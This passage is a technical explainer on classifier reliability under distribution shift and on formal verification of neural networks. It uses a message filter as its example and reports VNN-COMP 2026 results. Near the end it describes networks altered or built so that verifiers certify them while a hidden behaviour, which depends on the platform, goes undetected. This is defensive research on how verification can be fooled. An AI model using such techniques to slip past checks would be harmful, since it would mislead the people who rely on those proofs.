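Theoretical guarantees are weak when the inputs change. Under a standard bound, accuracy can change by no more than the distance between the distributions of old and new inputs, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of labelled inputs. If that distance is 0.1, a filter with a 1% failure rate on the old messages could have a rate anywhere from 0% to 11% on the new ones.

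In practice, researchers found a much tighter relationship between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted one against the other. On ImageNet-V2, the new ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues, 219 models lay almost exactly on a line (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). Models also followed a line on satellite images from later years and under several other shifts. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it.

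The line is straight only after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to move. For ImageNet-V2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a = 0.946 and b = −0.309. A model with 76% held-out accuracy should then score about 64% on the new images, and one with 86% should score about 76%. The held-out score gets the ranking right but is at least ten points too high as an estimate of accuracy.

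Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The worst involved classifiers that look for tumours in tissue slides, tested on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% there. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so the random seed was not the only cause.

The line is also less reassuring than its R² suggests. It covers models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with practically equal accuracy. Models can all lie close to a long line, yet those at the same position along it can still differ by more than a user would accept. This matters to a company choosing between filters with failure rates of 1.0% and 0.9%, because both are at nearly the same position.

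### What averaging hid

More recent work suggests that the line partly depends on how researchers build their test sets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched each of several popular shifted test sets for a large subset on which the pattern reversed. One test set involves classifying online comments as toxic or not, which is close to the message filter's job. Across all 52,823 shifted comments, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was +0.98. On a chosen 25,000 of them, it was −0.96, so models with better held-out scores tended to do worse.

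A search this large could find a reversal by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the comments using some of their 710 models and found that the correlation was still reversed on other models. The correlation stayed at +0.98 on random subsets of the same size and on the 25,000 comments that models most often got wrong, so the chosen comments were not simply the hardest ones.

Results on other data varied. For chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.85 on all 71,433 images and −0.83 on a selected subset of 50,000. For recognising objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 250 of 3,929 images. Selecting the images least like the training data did not reveal the reversals, so measuring how unusual an input is may not be a good way to detect such problems.

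Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the line can be an artefact of averaging over mixed examples. Their search shows that such subsets exist, but it doesn't show that any real group of users would send that mix of comments. A strong negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better-scoring models lost. Still, half of a test set is too large a share to dismiss as a corner case.

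Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, work out when a shifted test set can show whether a model relies on shortcuts. Under those conditions, accuracy on the original test set should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted one, yet it does for most of the popular test sets. The correlation may be so common partly because these test sets leave out the shifts that would break it. The filter with the better held-out score is a reasonable choice if the company expects ordinary drift in topics, but the correlation gives it little reason to trust that score if it expects senders to drop their links.

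### How wrong labels can reverse the line

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that higher accuracy on the original kind of input can go with lower accuracy on changed inputs when some training labels are wrong, the model fits every label exactly, and the inputs have many irrelevant features.

Suppose a reviewer mislabels a threat as harmless, and the message mentions Tuesday and a parcel. Its threatening words count towards the other label, so the filter can fit this example only by making "Tuesday" and "parcel" count towards "harmless". Each wrong label that the filter memorises adds weight to irrelevant features like these.

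On ordinary messages, this does little harm, because irrelevant features push the score in both directions and mostly cancel. Suppose a filter gives 50 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each, and each feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. Together they typically shift the score by 0.1 × 0.32 × √50, or about 0.22, which is too little to make the filter miss a threat with a score of 1.

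Now suppose the traffic changes and every irrelevant feature moves by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. The changes no longer cancel, so the threat's score drops by 0.1 × 0.25 × 50 = 1.25, to −0.25, and the filter lets the threat through. With only 20 such features, the score would have dropped by 0.5 and the filter would still have caught it. The effect of a coordinated shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while ordinary noise grows only with the square root of that number.

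Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a theorem for linear classifiers. The chance that the shift flips a correctly classified input is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of irrelevant features in use, τ and M are the smallest and largest of their weights, and γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights. C is the classifier's largest score, and σ is how much the shift varies from input to input. The theorem requires C to be at most kτγ, so the inputs must lie close enough to the boundary. The example meets this condition, since C is 1 and kτγ is 1.25. If σ is 0.032, Γ is about 62, so the flip is practically certain.

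More training data can raise a classifier's held-out accuracy while lowering its accuracy on shifted inputs. The extra data helps the model learn the relevant feature, but it also brings more wrong labels to memorise. This happened in a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of labels flipped. Without the flipped labels, both accuracies rose with more data. The shift was designed to oppose each trained model's own weights, which is close to a worst case, and the effect faded as the shift was turned away from that direction.

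They also trained about 400 networks on satellite images, with a 50% chance of corrupting each label. In 90% of the training images, the region matched the label, so the networks could use the region as a shortcut. The shifted test used real images from later years. Among networks that fitted every corrupted label, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the later images. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when the networks did not fit all the wrong labels, for instance because training stopped early. Without the shortcut, there was almost no relationship either way. On a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the relationship also changed from positive to negative as label noise increased.

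The satellite experiment shows that the reversal is possible, but not that it is common, since few companies would tolerate a dataset with half its labels corrupted. It also suggests an easy check. If reviewers know that about 2% of the training labels are wrong and the filter matches every training label, it has memorised mistakes, and the company should not assume that its best-scoring run will perform best on new traffic.

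### Estimating errors without labels

Two copies of a well-calibrated classifier disagree about as often as each is wrong, so the company could estimate its filter's failure rate by running two copies on new, unlabelled messages and measuring how often they disagree. But this estimate depends on calibration, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even where accuracy is partly preserved.

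Baek and colleagues used disagreement without assuming calibration. They took many pairs of networks and plotted how often each pair agreed on shifted data against how often it agreed on held-out data. Where the networks' accuracies on the two datasets followed a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels from the new data, and use it to predict a model's accuracy on that data from its held-out accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line predicts 66% for the model with 76% held-out accuracy, while the true accuracy line gives 64%.

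| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

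In the last two rows, the fit for agreement is poor wherever the fit for accuracy is poor, so a developer could tell without labels that the method is unsafe there. Where the fits were good, the method's estimates were within two percentage points on average. That is good enough for an image classifier that is wrong a third of the time, but useless for a filter with a 1% failure rate.

Disagreement also misses errors that all the copies share. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained networks with ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and measured the group's uncertainty about each image. Most of the extra errors on shifted data came from images where the group was uncertain, which is why disagreement can help detect errors. But on some images, all the networks confidently chose the same wrong class. For example,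 they classified planes photographed over the sea as ships. If every run of the company's recipe produces a classifier that relies on links, every copy will pass the same link-free threats, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that they are accurate.

Most current methods use the classifier's confidence instead, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen class. The average confidence over M new inputs serves as the estimate of accuracy:

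estimated accuracy = (1/M) Σ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the confidence on input i. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers first rescale the probabilities until the estimate matches the true accuracy on labelled data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, rescale each class separately. When one class is rare, networks tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, and a single correction for both can widen the gap.

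Separate correction also lets the company estimate more useful quantities than accuracy, such as the number of harmful messages the filter missed. Suppose the filter labels 9,840 of 10,000 new messages harmless and gives them an average 0.2% probability of being harmful. The company should expect about 20 of them to be harmful. If the average rises to 0.4% next month, the estimate doubles. In tests on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, the method of Li and colleagues cut the estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods. They mainly studied changes in how the input was recorded, such as a different scanner. The method probably works less well when a sender is trying to fool the filter.

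Other recent results are less encouraging. In the comparison in *ALSA* (2025), every competing method had an error above 10% on at least one dataset. The paper's own method stayed below 10% on every dataset, but it also has no guarantee.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can measure reliability on changed inputs without making an assumption. Suppose filter A relies on wording and filter B on links, and both correctly label every labelled message the company has. Next month, 1,000 new messages arrive without labels. The filters agree on 900 of them, and those labels are correct. The other 100 use threatening words but contain no links, so A labels them harmful and B labels them harmless.

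If the 100 messages are real threats, A has a failure rate of 0% and B one of 10%. If they are song lyrics that teenagers are quoting to each other, A's rate is 10% and B's is 0%. The labelled messages, the new messages and both filters are identical in the two cases. Any method that uses only these must therefore give the same estimate for A in both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least five percentage points in one of them.

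Because the filters disagree on 100 of the unlabelled messages, their failure rates must add up to at least 10%. The disagreements don't give a matching upper limit, since both filters could also be wrong on messages where they agree.

D'Amour and colleagues prove something similar about a simple network with one hidden layer. For any trained copy, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but hardly affects another copy with the same held-out error. The harmful shift depends on the copy's random weights, so one copy may do well on a test where another does poorly.

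Each method in this section relies on its own assumption. Reweighting by language assumes that P(y | x) is stable and that the old data include every kind of new message. The calculation with class frequencies assumes that threats look the same as they did in the old data. The agreement method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement, and confidence methods assume that a given confidence still means the same chance of being right. The company can't fully test these assumptions without labels from the new traffic.

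However, even a few labels help a lot. If the company knows that the 100 disputed messages are either all threats or all lyrics, reading one of them shows which. In a realistic mixture, reading 30 chosen at random would give a rough estimate of how many are threats. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* similarly argues for using scarce labels to learn how often the old classifier is right, rather than to train a new one, which may just fit the noise in so few examples.

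### Detecting a change is not detecting a failure

A shift detector raises an alarm when new inputs differ from old ones, but it does not measure errors. It might go off on New Year's Eve, when millions of people send nearly identical greetings, even though the filter is making fewer errors than usual. When a familiar emoji acquires a criminal meaning, the filter starts to miss drug sales, but the detector does not raise an alarm.

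Experiments confirm that the share of inputs a detector classes as familiar can be a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured both for 50 trained copies of a classifier on several sets of radar images. The two had no significant correlation on most of the sets and a weak one (about 0.3) on the remaining set.

Detectors that work from a classifier's own outputs or internal layers also depend on how that classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested such detectors on 56 image classifiers with different training. Detection tended to improve as held-out accuracy rose to about 76%, then got worse as accuracy rose further. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), several classifiers trained on data with many wrong labels had nearly the same accuracy but differed widely in how well they picked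 out unfamiliar inputs. So if the company's detector reads the filter's internal layers, the company has to retest the detector whenever it replaces the filter, even if the new filter has the same held-out score.

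## How does formal verification prove something about a network?

Formal verification analyses a classifier's weights, so its result can cover a whole region of inputs, whereas tests and shift detectors rely on running the classifier on examples.

Local robustness, the usual target, has an exact definition. Take an input x₀ that the classifier correctly puts in class c, and let f_j(x) be its score for class j. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

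f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the condition allows every pixel in a photograph to change by up to ε at once. The classifier of Kohli and colleagues that mistook a sloth for a race car failed this condition at ε = 0.0078.

Subtracting one score from another adds one more layer, so a verifier can treat the difference as the output of a slightly larger network. It then has to decide whether this output stays above zero throughout the region. Most tools first search for a counterexample by picking points in the region and following the gradient towards lower outputs. If that fails, they compute a lower bound, which the output provably cannot fall below. A lower bound above zero proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because it may be too far below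 the output's true minimum.

A network with a single ReLU is enough to compare the main methods. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2, for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that g(x) > −0.1. The property is true, since g(x) is x/2 for positive x and −x/2 for negative x, and so never falls below 0. We can see this from a sketch, but nobody can sketch a function of 150,000 pixel values.

### Intervals and straight lines

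Interval bounds are the cheapest method. The verifier sends a range through the network instead of a single value. If the inputs of a layer Wx + b lie between l and u, its outputs cannot be lower than

W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the lower bound is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This is correct but too low to prove anything. No x actually gives −0.5, because ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is zero or negative, while x/2 is 0.5 only when x is 1. The calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary separately.

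The error in interval bounds grows from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives an example in which one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, but interval bounds give −4 to 4.

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this by writing its bounds as linear formulas in the original input. The only obstacle is a ReLU whose input can fall on either side of zero. CROWN encloses it between two straight lines,

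λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where l and u are now the lowest and highest values of the ReLU's input, and the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a linear formula in the input. The minimum of such a formula over the region is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller.

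In the example, the lower line gives

g(x) ≥ λx − x/2 = (λ − 1/2)x.

With a slope of 0, the right-hand side is −x/2, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. With a slope of 1, it is x/2, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1, so neither slope gives a better bound than intervals do.

A common rule is to pick whichever of these two slopes leaves less area between the lines (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*). Here the areas are equal, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. A small area at one ReLU also doesn't guarantee a good bound at the output, which is what matters.

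In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) choose the slopes by their effect on the output. Their method is called α-CROWN, where α stands for the slopes. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a weaker one. The verifier can therefore adjust the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights, and stop as soon as the proof succeeds. In the example, the lower bound for slope λ is −|λ − 1/2|. A slope of 0.2 gives −0.3, and a slope of 0.45 gives −0.05, which already proves the property. The best slope, 1/2, gives the true minimum of 0.

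### Splitting the problem

In a larger network, even the best lines may leave the bound too low. Branch and bound then divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. In the example, the natural split is at x = 0. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so g(x) = x/2, which is at least 0. Between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so g(x) = −x/2, which is also at least 0. Every x is in one of the two parts, so the property holds. If the property had been g(x) > 0.1, branch and bound would have found the counterexample x = 0.

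In an image classifier, the inputs that switch on a ReLU deep in the network have no such simple boundary, so the verifier usually splits on the ReLU itself. It assumes the ReLU is on in one branch and off in the other, and it has to use that assumption when it computes the bound. If it replaces ReLU(x) with x in the "on" branch but still lets x range from −1 to 1, x/2 can fall to −0.5, and the split does not improve the bound.

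β-CROWN fixes this, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, by adding the assumption to the bound with a multiplier β, which cannot be negative. Since x ≥ 0 in the "on" branch, subtracting βx can only lower the result:

g(x) ≥ x/2 − βx.

With β = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 for every x, which proves the property in this branch. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes.

All these methods are sound, meaning that, rounding errors aside, they never report a false property as proved. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are incomplete because they can fail to prove a true property. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Branch and bound can be complete because a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once every ReLU is fixed as on or off.

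Xu and colleagues found that this argument can fail because some combinations of "on" and "off" are impossible. For example, if one ReLU is on only when x > 0.5 and another only when x < 0, no input switches on both. A method that overlooks the contradiction can compute a low bound for a branch that contains no inputs, and the verifier then never finishes the proof. Their verifier detects such branches with linear programming, which is slower but accounts for all the constraints, and uses it only when necessary. It was about 30 times faster than a basic verifier that used linear programming for every branch.

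### Why the cost can explode

Bollig's network had three ReLUs, so there were at most eight combinations to work through by hand. A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that quickly verified every such network could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

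The proof works by making a network imitate logic. Let the inputs A, B and C lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The formula

1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

then equals 1 if the statement "A or B or not C" is true, and 0 if it is false. Another formula, A − ReLU(2A − 1), is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1, so it can rule out the values in between. With enough of these pieces, finding a counterexample means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a whole list of such statements, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

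This result is about the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four of the competing tools solved all 100 networks built in this way from logic problems with up to 100 variables.

Reluplex also did much better than the worst case suggests. It verified properties of 45 prototype networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Previous specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex looks for a counterexample by choosing values for all the units at once, even if some break the ReLU rule. It then corrects those values, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when the corrections are not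 enough.

Verification time depends mainly on how many ReLUs the bounds leave undecided. Suppose a ReLU's input is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, which equals 1.0 at the original values x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. If x₁ and x₂ can each change by 0.1, the ReLU's input stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the ReLU is always on and needs no split. If they can each change by 0.6, its input ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, and the verifier may have to consider the on and off cases separately. Each split can double the number of branches. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore recomputes the bounds after every split, which can settle other ReLUs and keep the search smaller.

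A larger ε leaves more ReLUs undecided. A deeper network does too, because the bounds loosen from layer to layer. One set of tasks in the competition contains networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes them harder to verify.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, but it gives a different kind of guarantee and requires replacing the original classifier, f, with a new one, g. To classify an input, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each number in the input is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Similar inputs produce largely overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so the share of copies that receive each answer changes only gradually as the input changes.

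Suppose f gives class c to a share p of all possible noisy copies of x₀, and p is more than half. Then g gives class c to every x with

‖x − x₀‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where ‖x − x₀‖₂ is the straight-line distance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function from the accuracy line. The proof looks for the worst possible f. Of all classifiers that give class c to the same share p of the copies, the one whose share falls fastest as the input moves has a flat boundary between its classes. Moving a distance d straight towards that boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by d/σ. The share therefore stays above one half until d reaches σ Φ⁻¹(p), and for any other f it falls no faster.

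The true p is unknown, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If f gives class c to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is above 0.997 with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is about 0.69. Getting class c for all of 100,000 copies would raise it only to about 1.0. In a photograph with 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.69 allows one number to change by 0.69, or all of them by about 0.0018. By comparison, the change that turned the sloth into a race car was up to 0.0078 per pixel.

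The guarantee applies to g, so a company that certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee. Deploying g might mean running f 1,000 times on every input. The original classifier also has to work well on noisy inputs, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. For the message filter, the noise would have to be random deletions or replacements of words, which needs a different formula. Statistical methods are also appearing in verification tools. Ladner and colleagues list two, NNV and n2v, that offer probabilistic guarantees. NNV's are meant for networks too large for its exact methods.

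### How far the tools reach in 2026

The competition is the best available measure of what verifiers can do. Its main track in July 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above with several refinements. It settled 3,164 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 (92%). PyRAT settled 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

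The advanced methods make the most difference in finding proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on eight of the 24 sets of tasks.

| Network | Weights | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
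|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
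| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, but some of these allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few ReLUs undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the tool failed to settle more than a third of their tasks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This result is hard to trust because the set's designers had removed nearly all the tasks with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other tasks, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

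Several sets also exclude tasks that basic methods could solve, so the shares in the table don't show how often verification succeeds on ordinary inputs. Better evidence comes from six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Before choosing competition tasks from them, the set's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified robustness, the share of test images for which the tool proved local robustness, was 66.0% at ε = 0.0078. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%, which leaves about 11% that the network classified correctly but that have a counterexample.

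A wider version of the same network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool proved robustness for only 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14.3%. Networks trained for this purpose are also less accurate. Jordan's ordinary CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 94%, around ten points more than these two.

The sentence classifiers are the most similar to the message filter. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 ReLUs then uses to classify the sentence. To write the specifications, the designers took a sentence, made variants with changed letters or words, and had a language model rephrase it. They then took the smallest box containing the points for all these sentences, and the verifier had to prove that the network gives every point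 in the box the right class.

The winner settled all 1,080 of these tasks, each within 20 seconds, but 61% of the answers were counterexamples. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proofs cover only the small network, not the much larger language model that produces the numbers. They also don't cover a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

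### Larger networks and transformers

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways to share the work between two graphics processors (GPUs). The first divides both the weights and the calculations. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory on each GPU from about 27 gigabytes to 13.5. But in deeper networks, it had to use interval bounds for some layers. With six layers, the final bounds differed by as much as 792 from those computed on a single GPU, which makes them useless for most proofs.

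The second way divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when it is needed. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. It saved almost no memory in branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the memory. In one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. The experiments did not include sharing the slopes between GPUs, which is the obvious next step.

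Transformers pose a further problem because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. Which bound is tighter depends on q and k. When q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first bound is 3, and the second is exact. When the signs are reversed, the first bound is exact and the second is 3.

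An earlier method always used the first formula. Liu and colleagues mix the two,

qk ≤ (1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(k − q + 1),

and choose α for each product by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. They compared the methods on 1,400 tasks, using classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. For models with six layers, the new method proved robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. For TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, the figure was about 2.7. The methods performed much the same on models with one layer. Each task changed only one word, so the results say little about a sender who rewrites a whole message.

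For full-size language models, researchers can so far verify only individual parts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study GPT-2 and models with one to two billion weights, one layer at a time, and prove bounds on how far a layer can differ from a simpler network used to interpret it. Their verifier could not follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they built a new region at each layer from sampled inputs. The results for separate layers therefore don't combine into a proof about the model's output.

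Faster tools would not always help, because the property to be proved may be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

Many classifiers in use are far too large for verifiers to handle in full. A standard vision transformer has about 86 million weights, over a thousand times as many as the networks in the competition. WildGuard, one of the guard models that Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned, has about seven billion. Some useful classifiers, such as the malware and collision-avoidance networks, are small enough to verify today. A company that wants a proof about its message filter could put a small classifier on top of a fixed language model and verify only the classifier, as in the sentence tasks.

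## What can be wrong with a proof that succeeds?

Suppose a verifier proves every property the messaging company wrote down for the small classifier in its filter. The classifier can still violate one of them on an input the proof covers, because computers round numbers and most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, or because the verifier has a bug. The classifier can also satisfy every property and still fail the filter's users, because the company wrote down the wrong properties.

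### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits and works out 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 from left to right rounds 1,004 to 1,000, subtracts 1,000 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 4.

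The 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default keeps about seven digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller. But one layer of a network can add up thousands of numbers, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the server processes at once. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

A theorem that holds in exact arithmetic can also fail when a computer rounds its results. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that the 32-bit version can fall, returning 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a number roughly three millionths larger.

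Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a formula computed with exact numbers. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of the program that runs, whatever order of operations that program might use. Running a theoretically sound verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound, because its proofs are still about the formula.

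### How often does rounding break a proof?

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) was the first systematic search for false proofs of this kind. Jia and Rinard took 32 test images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 and dimmed each one until a complete verifier could only just prove local robustness. They then looked for a nearby image that the running program put in a different class, repeating the search with five mathematically equivalent ways of computing the same layers. They found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases, and 32 of these came from one fast method with larger rounding errors than the others.

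The dimmed images were close to the limit of what the verifier could prove, which made the search much easier. False proofs were harder to find for a verifier with looser bounds. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false proofs for them.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether loose bounds are protection enough. The method in question uses a number L, the most that the gap between the top score and another class's score can change per unit of distance in the input. An input is robust if

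gap > L × ε.

With a gap of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the class can't change. L has to hold for all inputs, so it is usually much larger than necessary near any one of them, and the gap usually shrinks by less than this bound allows.

Murray attacked a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose code has a formal proof of correctness. For three ordinary image classifiers, the search found no false certificate on any test image at the usual values of ε. It found false certificates only at values of around a millionth or less, which are too small to matter in practice. So rounding is probably a minor worry if the company trains its own filter and uses a method with some slack.

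The risk is much greater if someone else supplies the weights. Murray altered the three classifiers to magnify their rounding errors, which lowered the accuracy of each by less than two percentage points. The certifier still certified thousands of test images, and the search refuted 24 certificates for one model, 204 for another and 370 for the third (between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued).

Szász and colleagues made networks that work normally on some computer systems and misclassify nearly everything on others. The same network could be 98.11% or 0.11% accurate, depending on where it ran. They tried ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, and all ten missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. The verifiers had no information about where the networks would run, as is normal. A company that downloads a network from a stranger should not treat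 a robustness proof as evidence that the network has no backdoor.

### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are large, complicated programs, so they have bugs. These bugs are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer when a tool reports a proof on a difficult task and no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set of vision transformers, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound.

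Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this problem by building networks with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right nearly everywhere around them, then kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks had failed to find. A verifier has a bug if it reports a proof that a network is right throughout a region containing one of these points. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported such proofs.

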